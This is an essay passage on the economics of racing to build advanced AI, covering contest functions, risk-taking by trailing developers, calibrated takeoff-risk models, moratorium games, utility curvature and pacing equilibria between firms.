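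## Prizes that go mostly to the winner

How fast a developer wants to go depends on how much a lead is worth to it. It has little reason to hurry if being a month ahead brings only slightly more revenue, but it may accept considerably more danger if that month decides who gets the market. If the payoff rises steeply enough with the size of the lead, that alone might explain the speed of the AI race. Calculating how steep the rise must be requires a contest function.

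### From a lead to a chance of winning

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of contest function. Let x₁ and x₂ be the efforts or positions of two rivals, and p₁ the first rival's chance of winning, or its share of the prize. In the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock used to study lobbying, the chance depends on how many times larger one effort is than the other:

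p₁ = x₁ᵐ/(x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ)

In the logistic form it depends on the difference between them (exp is the exponential function):

p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−k(x₁ − x₂)))

The numbers m and k measure decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead determines the winner. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe the two extremes: at zero the contest is a lottery that ignores effort, and as decisiveness grows without limit the highest effort becomes certain to win. They also explain that the logistic formula follows if each rival's performance is its effort plus a random amount of luck (with a particular distribution) and the best performance wins. In that formula, k is higher when luck matters less.

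Suppose again that two developers have models that score 101 and 100, and that the market is worth $100 billion. The last column compares the leader's expected revenue with the $50 billion it would get if the scores were equal.

| Ratio form | Logistic form | Leader's chance | Value of the one-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | k = 0.01 | 50.2% | $0.25 billion |
| m = 10 | k = 0.1 | 52.5% | $2.5 billion |
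| m = 100 | k = 1 | 73% | $23 billion |
| m = 500 | k = 5 | 99.3% | $49 billion |

Suppose two developers are tied, and one could gain a point by skipping safety tests that it values at $1 billion. It would keep the tests in the first row and skip them in every other row.

Extra effort adds most to a developer's chance of winning when the race is close. In the logistic form, one more unit of effort adds about k·p(1 − p) to that chance. This is k/4 when the rivals are level, but only 0.09k for a developer that already has a 90 per cent chance.

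The choice of formula can determine whether a model produces a race. In the ratio form, if neither side is making any effort, either one can take the whole prize with the smallest effort, so mutual restraint is never an equilibrium. In the logistic form, the same effort gains only a little. In Hirshleifer's example of this form, with a prize of 100, k = 0.04 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, neither side gains by starting to compete.

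### Gambling from behind

Suppose a developer's model scores 90, its rival has finished at 100, and the best model takes the whole market. The developer can add 5 points for certain, or try an untested method that has a 20 per cent chance of adding 20 points and otherwise adds nothing. The untested method adds only 4 points on average, but it gives the developer a 20 per cent chance of winning with a score of 110, whereas the safe improvement leaves it losing at 95. A developer paid in proportion to its score would take the safe improvement.

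When the only outcomes are winning and losing, a developer maximises its expected utility by maximising its chance of winning. This holds whatever the shape of its utility curve, so the choice doesn't depend on its attitude to risk.

*Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) models a contest in which rivals gamble even when they start level. Each player starts with the same sum and privately plays a game that usually loses money on average. Players may stop when they like, must stop if they go bankrupt, and win a prize if they stop with the most money. If all the others stopped immediately, one player could almost certainly win by playing until it was slightly ahead, so stopping immediately is not an equilibrium. When the game is fair and two players start with 100 each, each is equally likely to end with any amount between 0 and 200, and so has a one in four chance of losing more than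 half its money. Expected losses are highest when the game is only slightly unfavourable, because players then keep going for longer. If one player starts out weaker, it takes more risk than its rival.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models two rivals who can see each other's progress. Each can advance steadily or make a risky move, and only the current leader can win. The follower makes the risky move, however poor its average return, until it is so far behind that it drops out. It keeps gambling for longer when the prize is larger relative to running costs. The leader advances steadily if the risky move is worse on average than steady progress. If the risky move is somewhat better on average, the leader also makes it when the follower is close to giving up, to push the follower out.

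In both models, "risk" means uncertain progress, so a prize that depends on rank makes a trailing developer dangerous only if the unlikely bets it takes are also unsafe, such as letting AI systems do research unsupervised. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader.

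### A model of the race with and without the prize

Gan tests whether the AI race needs such a prize by modelling the race with the prize and then without it. Three developers go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. Slower development usually lowers the risk of catastrophe, because it gives safety research more time. Gan uses a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Gan assumes that full speed means putting half of all computing power into research.

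If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. The chance of winning the prize is a logistic contest function of the developers' arrival dates, so each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by exp(k).

Danger builds up over the takeoff as cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.39. If all three developers are at full speed, a month's delay by all of them lowers H by 0.083, or 8.3 per cent a month in Gan's notation. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 73 per cent. Call this saving V. A developer compares it with what it gains by arriving a month earlier:

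1. It receives its payoff sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate r, here 0.25 per cent.
2. It takes some of the chance of winning from its rivals. This is worth k(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of developers and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, here one half.
3. Its own speed adds only V/N to the hazard, because the other developers' systems contribute the rest.

The developer stops speeding up when the gains equal the added hazard. Multiplying both sides by N gives

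V = Nr + k(N − 1)π.

Without a contest, k is zero and developers stop at V = Nr, or 0.75 per cent. If a common rule sets the same research share for everybody, no developer gets ahead and all of the hazard counts, so the best rule has V = r, or 0.25 per cent. The hazard externality is the difference, 0.5 percentage points. At full speed a month's delay saves 8.3 per cent, far more than 0.75, so developers influenced only by discounting and the hazard externality would slow down. For developers to stay at full speed, the contest must account for the other 7.5 points, which requires k = 0.075.

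The table shows what happens when Gan removes one force or both. The 37 months in the second row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Computing power in research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, neither force | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

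Racing adds 69 percentage points to the risk, bringing it to 75 per cent. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 per cent, so the contest appears to explain 91 per cent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, which leaves the contest to explain the remaining 27 points, or 39 per cent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the externality multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it creates gives the prize three times as much weight relative to that hazard as one that counts all of it.

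With a full-speed risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second. The average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality is the larger cause.

The model also gives a reason for conditional restraint. If only one developer slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That fall is 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would bring.

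### How far the fit can be trusted

Gan set the size of the prize separately, then chose, rather than measured, the value of k that makes the model's developers race at the speed he had assumed. The contest term therefore includes any other motive for speed that the model omits. By the same equation, a discount rate of about 33 per cent a year, instead of the assumed 3 per cent, would produce the same speed with no contest. Some mistaken beliefs would too. If the developers thought the full-speed risk was 10 per cent, they would think a month's delay saved only 0.63 per cent. This is less than 0.75, so they would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a prize. The calculation shows that if developers know the risk is 75 per cent, something must make them race much faster than the assumed discount rate and the hazard externality would, but it does not show that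 a contest is the cause.

No value of k reproduces the assumed speed if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, because discounting and the hazard externality are then more than enough to produce that speed. The contest explains less of the gap as the assumed risk falls towards that limit. Even when removed first, it explains 58 per cent of the gap at a risk of 20 per cent, 35 per cent at 15 and none at 11.8. Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 per cent covers nearly all of this range, but it is for AI development in general, which should be less dangerous than a full-speed takeoff.

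The fit also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Each month is then so dangerous that going slowly adds a lot of exposure, and a developer whose rivals choose 50 per cent does better by nearly stopping or by going as fast as possible. The contest still matters in a short takeoff. With k kept at 0.075 and a nine-month takeoff, developers put 95 per cent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. No k fits, either, if a year's pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49 per cent, or if more than about 79 per cent of the hazard comes from having dangerous systems in use rather than from training new ones.

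Where the model does fit, it requires a fairly mild contest. With k = 0.075, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time instead of a third. Halving k cuts research to 8 per cent of computing power and the risk to 49 per cent, while doubling k raises them to 95 and 81 per cent. An independent estimate of decisiveness would therefore be a good test of this explanation.

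### Decisiveness, safety and a possible moratorium

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put a logistic contest function into the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which the highest score always wins. Consider two equally capable states that know they are equal, with safety level s and enmity e as before. If one state lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by kε/4. Winning rather than losing is worth es to it, so it gains kesε/4. It also bears the extra risk in the half of cases in which it wins, which costs it ε/2. Gain and cost are equal at

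s = 2/(ke).

At e = 1, both states take every precaution if k is 2 or less. The risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent at k = 4 and 80 per cent at k = 10. A winner-take-all prize therefore need not lead to a dangerous race if luck has enough influence on who wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk, unless it is zero, always rises with decisiveness when each state knows only its own capability or when no state knows any. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher at the decisive extreme than at the indecisive one. Decisiveness (k) also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In their worked case, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous when k is above 6 and safer when it is below. States that know they are close in capability quickly become more careful as luck begins to matter, while a state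 that knows only that it is weak changes its behaviour more slowly. The 2013 warning about information therefore holds for very decisive races.

They also find that the states take fewer precautions when the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster. Each state still gets the full competitive benefit of cutting its own safety but causes only part of the risk. In the build-or-pause game, a second source of danger could persuade a developer to stay out, but these states can only choose how careful to be.

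Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the atomic bomb as evidence, interpreting its development as a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was working in secret and greatly increasing its funding. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which could explain the secrecy and the increased funding even if the race had not become more decisive.

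Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would both accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Each state races or pauses. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage. A number σ, which they call technological uncertainty, makes the outcome depend less on capability, so 1/σ plays the part of decisiveness. For two level states, neither gains by breaking a joint pause if

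C ≥ W(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))/0.3 − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, joint restraint is an equilibrium only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good (C ≥ 1.6). Making the prize less lopsided (W = 0.7) or the race less predictable (σ = 0.2) lowers this threshold to about 0.8, and either change alone is enough. At the original values, a joint race also remains an equilibrium until C reaches 8.9, so the states face a stag hunt when C is between 1.6 and 8.9.

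A capability gap changes the result. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and racing gives a boost of 0.15, then for any C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely, while the follower has a chance only if it takes risks. Roussel and his co-authors call this "subversion".

In the paper's formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures luck in who gets there first. The paper partly describes σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but the formulas do not include that doubt. The paper also argues, from polls, open letters and government summits, that states increasingly fear losing control of AI and that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. These sources show concern, but not whether any government's C is above or below 1.6. Two of the paper's co-authors work at the Future of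 Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

### Losses that fall on others

A developer's payoffs can also favour gambling when it has no rival. Under limited liability, a company's owners lose at most what they have invested, and others bear any further losses. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion can release a system that earns it $5 billion with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise does $100 billion of damage. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the release loses $5.5 billion on average. But the owners can lose only their $20 billion, so on average they gain 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20, or $2.5 billion. If the developer were worth $200 billion and had to pay for all the damage, its owners would refuse to release the system.

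Stock options have a similar effect on managers and employees. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and its holder doesn't use it if the share is worth less. Suppose the fixed price is $100, and a careful plan will bring the share to $110, while a risky one will bring it to $160 or $40 with equal probability. The risky plan is worse for shareholders, who get $100 on average instead of $110. But an option pays $10 under the careful plan and either $60 or nothing under the risky one, an average of $30. A manager paid in options may therefore prefer the risky plan. Economists call such rewards convex, meaning that a gain adds more to the reward than an equal loss takes away.

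Both mechanisms are compatible with consistent preferences, but they fit the AI race less well than a contest does. A convex reward gives a developer no particular reason to want its rivals to slow down, so it cannot produce conditional restraint by itself. Limited liability matters most to companies with little to lose. At the valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was seeking, its owners would in principle bear the full cost of most accidents. The limit would protect them only in a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, and there it would enlarge the hazard externality. Options could distort decisions at a company of any size, but the effect depends on how many options the decision-makers hold compared with ordinary shares, and on how far the share price is from the options' fixed price.

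### Whether AI markets are winner-take-all

The commercial evidence does not suggest that the first developer to arrive takes the whole market. In 2026, investors were willing to put very large sums into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the same time. High valuations alone prove little, because a one-in-three chance of an enormous prize is also worth a lot. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also survived their delays, at some commercial cost, as one would expect in the moderately decisive kind of contest that Gan's calibration requires. Gan gives one reason, that customers can switch to a later model. However, these delays were short, and the developers' accounts of what they lost are not independent evidence.

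Better estimates are hard to get. Jia and colleagues warn that estimating contest functions raises problems of data and causation. In AI, a developer that expects to win can raise more money and spend more on research, so a link between spending and success need not mean that spending caused the success. There have also been few changes of leader to study, and none at the stage Gan models, where AI does most of the research.

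Today's market may be a poor guide to the prize developers have in mind. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and a government that believes this will race even if the belief is false. It also matters how near the finish seems. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) use a model in which developers share a revenue of 4 in every round and the first to finish receives 10,000. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the final prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the revenue. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 a round and hardly matters. In the short race, if unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, unsafe development spreads at any risk of disaster between 33 and 78 per cent, although all the developers would do better if everyone were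 careful. In the long race, when the risk is low, developers are more cautious than is good for them as a group. Developers that share a market peacefully now could therefore start to race once they believe the finish is close.

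## How the value placed on wealth, power and survival changes the risk accepted

A contest function gives a developer's chance of winning the prize, but not how much the developer values it. A tenfold rise in income could transform one person's life but mean little to someone who is already rich. If developers value extra wealth or power differently from other people, they may accept risks that others would refuse, even with no rival close behind.

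A utility curve is concave if each extra unit gained adds less utility than the last, linear if it adds the same, and convex if it adds more. If the curve is bounded, utility never exceeds a fixed limit, however large the gain. People with concave curves are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average, while people with convex curves prefer the gamble.

### When the curve matters

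Many models of the race have only three outcomes: a developer wins safely, a rival wins safely, or there is a catastrophe. In these models the curve has no effect of its own. Suppose the winner ends up with $100 billion, the loser with $25 billion, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. With utility rescaled so that catastrophe is 0 and winning is 1, losing is worth 1 − e, where

e = (u(win) − u(lose))/(u(win) − u(catastrophe)).

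This e, the enmity, is 0.75 if utility is linear in money, 0.5 if utility is the square root of money, and 0.94 if it is the square of money. In Armstrong's race between two teams, where neither knows its own or the other's capability (with μ = 1), the corresponding risks of catastrophe are 33 per cent, zero and 47 per cent. Risk aversion makes the teams more careful only by raising the utility of losing relative to that of winning. A developer with square-root utility that would keep just $6.25 billion after losing also has an enmity of 0.75, so it behaves exactly like the linear one, and an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour in the race.

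The same rescaling simplifies the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues by combining the winner's advantage W and the cost of catastrophe C into a single enmity, W/(1 + C). Joint restraint requires a C of at least 1.6 when W is 1, and at least about 0.8 when W is 0.7. Both thresholds are the same condition, an enmity of no more than 0.39.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) extends the idea to outcomes that are good or bad by degrees, arguing that some single probability of a very good or catastrophic outcome would lead to equivalent conclusions. This works for any one choice, but the equivalent probability changes with the size of the gain, by an amount that depends on the curve.

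### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists often describe the value of consumption with a family of curves that have constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption, γ measures risk aversion, and ū is a constant that sets the value of being alive relative to death, which has a utility of 0. Risk aversion is constant in that people, rich or poor, would give up the same percentage of their consumption to avoid a gamble over a given percentage of it. A γ of 0 makes the curve linear, and a negative γ makes it convex. With log utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With a γ of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility approaches a ceiling of ū. Utility has this ceiling whenever γ is above 1.

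In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) used these curves to ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for growth. He set ū using the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, which is roughly six times average consumption. If today's consumption is 1, today's utility is therefore 6, and ū is 6 for log utility and 7 for a γ of 2.

Suppose AI will either raise everybody's consumption tenfold at once or kill everybody. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − u(1)/u(10), where u(1) is 6. With log utility, u(10) is 6 + 2.3, or 8.3, so the limit is 28 per cent. With a γ of 2, u(10) is 7 − 0.1, or 6.9, so the limit is 13 per cent. At that γ, even infinite consumption would give a utility of only 7, so no gain in consumption could justify a risk above about 14 per cent.

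| Highest acceptable risk if consumption rises | Twofold | Tenfold | A hundredfold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (γ = −1) | 20% | 89% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Linear (γ = 0) | 14% | 60% | 94% | 100% |
| Log (γ = 1) | 10% | 28% | 43% | 100% |
| γ = 1.5 | 9% | 19% | 23% | 25% |
| γ = 2 | 8% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| γ = 3 | 6% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The curves give fairly similar answers for a doubling, and diverge only for the enormous gains that some people expect from advanced AI.

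In Jones's first model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption. With log utility, the value of life rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a total risk of 33 per cent. With a γ of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having taken a 4 per cent risk. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, it should not start with either curve. Jones says he made up the two annual risks, so the results show how sensitive the decision is to the assumptions and are not estimates of how long to run AI.

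His second model has a one-time risk and allows for the 2 per cent growth that would have happened anyway. The highest acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth is 35 per cent with a curve very close to log, 4.9 per cent with a γ of 2, and 1.9 per cent with a γ of 3. With a γ of 2, even immediate infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1 per cent. This is half of the 14 per cent in the table, because ordinary growth would in time bring half of that benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus put AI's contribution to the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 3 percentage points. At that risk, a society with a γ of 2 would accept 10 per cent growth and one with a γ of 3 would not, while both would refuse it at a 10 per cent risk.

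Jones models a single planner who counts everyone's interests and has no rivals. The planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the planner does.

### From a planner to a race

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), takes the arrival of AI as given and calculates how much society should spend on safety. He assumes a γ of 2, a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, and that spending could halve this risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, even if people care nothing about future generations. Across ten million combinations of assumptions the average is 8.1 per cent, although in a third of them the risk is too small, or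 too hard to reduce, to justify spending anything. Ordinary, selfish preferences can therefore justify very large safety budgets. Jones notes that AI laboratories impose huge externalities on everyone else, but he does not model how they compete.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, puts Jones's planner into a race like Armstrong's. Two teams choose how much AI to use, and each unit raises consumption by 10 per cent and adds a 1 per cent existential risk. The winner's choice sets growth and risk for both teams, and the loser consumes 30 per cent less than the winner. A follower can overtake only by using enough extra AI to close the gap, which adds to the risk. As both teams get richer, the follower cares less about the 30 per cent of consumption relative to staying alive, until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. To stay ahead, the leader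 has to use enough AI to make overtaking not worthwhile for the follower.

With log utility and a gap of 1.8 units, the race ends with a 75 per cent risk of extinction, compared with 33 per cent under the planner. Expected utility is 4.9, below the 6 that everyone would have without AI. Currie's formula leaves out the extra growth the follower would create by overtaking. The last column of the table includes this growth. The second row applies both calculations to γ = 2.

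| Risk of extinction | Planner | Race, Currie's formula | Race, with the follower's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 33% | 75% | 91% |
| γ = 2 | 4% | 12% | 15% |

Competition raises the risk with either utility curve, but risk-averse teams that race still take less risk than a planner with log utility would choose. In this model, faster growth makes teams more cautious, because those that expect to be rich have more to lose. Currie doubts that this would matter much in practice, and finds it hard to imagine China giving up a race because the United States promised enough growth for everyone. A follower that starts out poorer is also more willing to gamble.

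### Money, influence and control

Successful developers should be cautious, because extra money is worth less to people who are already rich. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post, puts people's measured risk aversion at around 1.5. At that level, an average American would accept a risk of up to 25 per cent for unlimited consumption. Someone who already consumes a hundred times the average would accept only 2.5 per cent, because they have little left to gain. With log utility, the same rich person would accept an 18 per cent risk for another tenfold rise in consumption. A founder's wish for personal luxury can therefore explain racing at risks of 10 per cent or more only if the founder is much less risk-averse than most people.

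Many founders want influence more than luxury, and extra influence may not lose value the way extra luxury does. A person who has one house has less use for a second, but someone who wants to cure diseases or settle other planets could find projects for a thousand times as many resources. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, speculates that human utility is convex when people have very little, then concave, and finally linear once they have satisfied their own needs and care mostly about the wider world.

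Suppose a developer would have 20 per cent of the influence over the future if everyone paused. If it races and there is no catastrophe, it is equally likely to end up with 60 or 5 per cent. A developer that values influence by its square root would race at any risk of catastrophe below 10 per cent. The limit is 38 per cent if it values influence linearly, and 78 per cent if it values influence by its square.

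These figures assume that the developer sees no value in a future shaped by others. If it values other people's influence at 80 per cent of its own, linear utility no longer leads to recklessness. A joint pause is then worth 20 + 0.8 × 80, or 84, and racing is worth 86.5 on average if there is no catastrophe, so the developer accepts a risk of at most 2.9 per cent. A developer that cares about the whole future in proportion to its size counts extinction as a very large loss. It has reason to race at high risk only if it also believes that the future would be far worse in someone else's hands, which is again a form of enmity.

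The value of control is one reason utility may be convex. In a company where the majority decides, going from 40 to 51 per cent of the votes is worth more than going from 10 to 21. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that power is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things, because an agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. Shared control may then be worth much less than half of full control. This argument applies only until an actor is dominant, after which it gains little from more control and has a great deal to lose.

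Status can work similarly, because people remember who was first. A scientist who cares only about being first to build superintelligence gets almost nothing from coming a close second, so they may take risks that would look reckless to anyone interested in the technology's benefits.

A reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out in a comment that convex actors should be rare among the powerful, because they keep gambling until they lose everything. But the few who survive become very powerful. If a thousand founders each stake all they have on five fair double-or-nothing coin tosses in a row, about 31 remain, each 32 times richer. An industry that has grown through large bets may therefore have leaders who like risk more than most people do. Those leaders may also just have judged the odds better.

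### The value of a longer life

Jones's cautious results reverse if AI also lengthens people's lives. Suppose that, in Jones's second model, AI halves the annual death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With 10 per cent growth, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent for a γ of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent for a γ of 3. The risk rises this much because an extra year of life makes up directly for a year lost to extinction, whereas extra consumption is worth less as people get richer. Caring more about the future does not necessarily make people more cautious. With hardly any discounting, the acceptable risk exceeds 90 per cent, because future generations would live longer too.

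In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the 2013 race model, considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it at once, rather than never, raises life expectancy if (1 − q) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where q is the risk that the launch kills everyone. By this measure, any risk below 97 per cent is acceptable. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit is 33 per cent.

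Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. To allow for this, Bostrom also uses a concave curve for years of life, with a γ of 0.26 taken from health economics. This lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only from 97 to 93 per cent. A person with this curve would still toss the coin if winning meant 102 more years of life instead of 40. Discounting future years at 3 per cent a year has a larger effect, lowering the limit to 44 per cent.

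People can also delay launch while safety research lowers the risk, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long they should wait. If the risk is now 25 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula without discounting implies that someone with 40 years left should want to wait just under three years. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about six, and someone with 20 should want to launch at once. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, the person with 40 years left should also want to launch at once. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest once a finished system is available to study, so he favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He adds that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good, and that his models alone do not support any particular policy.

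If the goal is to maximise expected years of life, a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies is no worse than certain death for 97 per cent of people and 1,400 years of life for the rest, a bargain that almost everyone would reject. That goal also gives no weight to future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls support for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he is 65, so someone with much to gain from longer life may still not want to hurry.

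### Developers and the public

The risk people accept depends on what they stand to gain. Axios remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 per cent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, but a flight saves a passenger only a few hours. Patients do accept dangerous surgery for a fatal illness, which is Bostrom's analogy for AI. The pandemic gives a better idea of what the public will pay for safety. According to Jones, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. He does not claim that this was the right amount, but it suggests that the public cares a good deal about small risks of death.

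A developer would race at a risk this public would refuse if they valued their own influence linearly or convexly and cared little about futures that others shape. Unusually low risk aversion about money would have the same effect. The prospect of longer life is less likely to make developers accept more risk than the public, since both would benefit. It would do so mainly if developers were older or more impatient than the public, or more confident that AI could extend life.

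The evidence that developers hold such preferences is thin. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones asked beside his log-utility result, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" He offered no measurements. A commenter on the LessWrong essay recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, described his own utility as linear in money, but Bankman-Fried did not run an AI laboratory. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* quotes Altman, shortly before he announced funding for an AI safety venture, predicting "great companies" in the meantime. That remark is about business prospects and is weak evidence of how much risk he would take to build such a company.

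Developers' wish for a joint pause is evidence against the more extreme curves. The linear developer in the influence example would race at a 25 per cent risk even if all its rivals stopped, so it would have no reason to ask them to stop. If Hassabis's support for a joint pause and Altman's rejection of a one-in-ten risk were sincere, neither man values influence in that way. The hope of living longer would explain these statements better. A person with 40 years left who puts the risk at 25 per cent would want everyone to slow down for about three years and then go ahead, which is close to what Amodei means by pacing. A risk-averse developer afraid of losing the contest might ask for the same thing.

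## Races over time, and doubt about whether a rival is rational

Unlike the players of a single-move game, real developers can watch one another and respond. As a result, they can behave in ways that look irrational from outside, even if they all have consistent preferences and know the danger.

### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard λ, the chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

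The simplest case has a constant hazard above the threshold and two firms that start level with it. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year and they run the risk λ. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at only g(α − β) but they run no risk. With a discount rate r, a firm that now earns 1 a year is worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race, and 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace.

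Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, racing is worth more than pacing only when the hazard is below 5 per cent a year. For example, if α is 16 per cent, β is 6 per cent, r is 15 per cent and the hazard is 3 per cent, racing is worth 12.5 years of current profit and pacing is worth 10. At a hazard of 6 per cent, racing is worth 9.1 years and pacing is still worth 10.

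Racing can still be an equilibrium above the line. When both firms slow to half speed, each loses 8 points of growth from its own slower development but regains 3 because its rival also slows, a net loss of 5. A firm that slows alone loses the full 8. So if its rival will race whatever happens, a leader slows down only when the hazard is above (1 − g)α, or 8 per cent.

| Hazard per year | Equilibria |
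|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 8% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 8% | Pacing only |

One of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples falls in the middle region. A firm with a small lead is exactly on the threshold. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader, in units of its initial profit. Waiting for its rival to catch up is worth 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, but 0.370 if the rival starts pacing once the two are level. The leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do later, so a firm can reject a mutually profitable slowdown without being confused about its interests.

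In the "racing only" region, racing is more profitable than pacing even when it is dangerous. At a hazard of 4 per cent a year, for example, firms that race for twenty years have a 55 per cent chance of disaster. The firms would pace at lower hazards if they counted the hazard externality. They would also do so if safety research were faster, because they would give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If g rises to 0.8, the two dividing lines fall to 2 and 3.2 per cent. However, when the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive even if safety research moves almost as fast as development.

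Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing. This threat is credible where racing is itself an equilibrium, and it works whenever firms earn at least as much by pacing as by racing. To an observer who arrived after a breach, the two firms would appear to be destroying value out of spite. Cooperation can also involve dangerous development. For some values in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing dangerously and both earn more than they would by pacing.

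### Hidden progress

Developers' internal models are usually ahead of their released ones. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A rival sees the model only when it is deployed, so a firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can build a lead before the rival responds.

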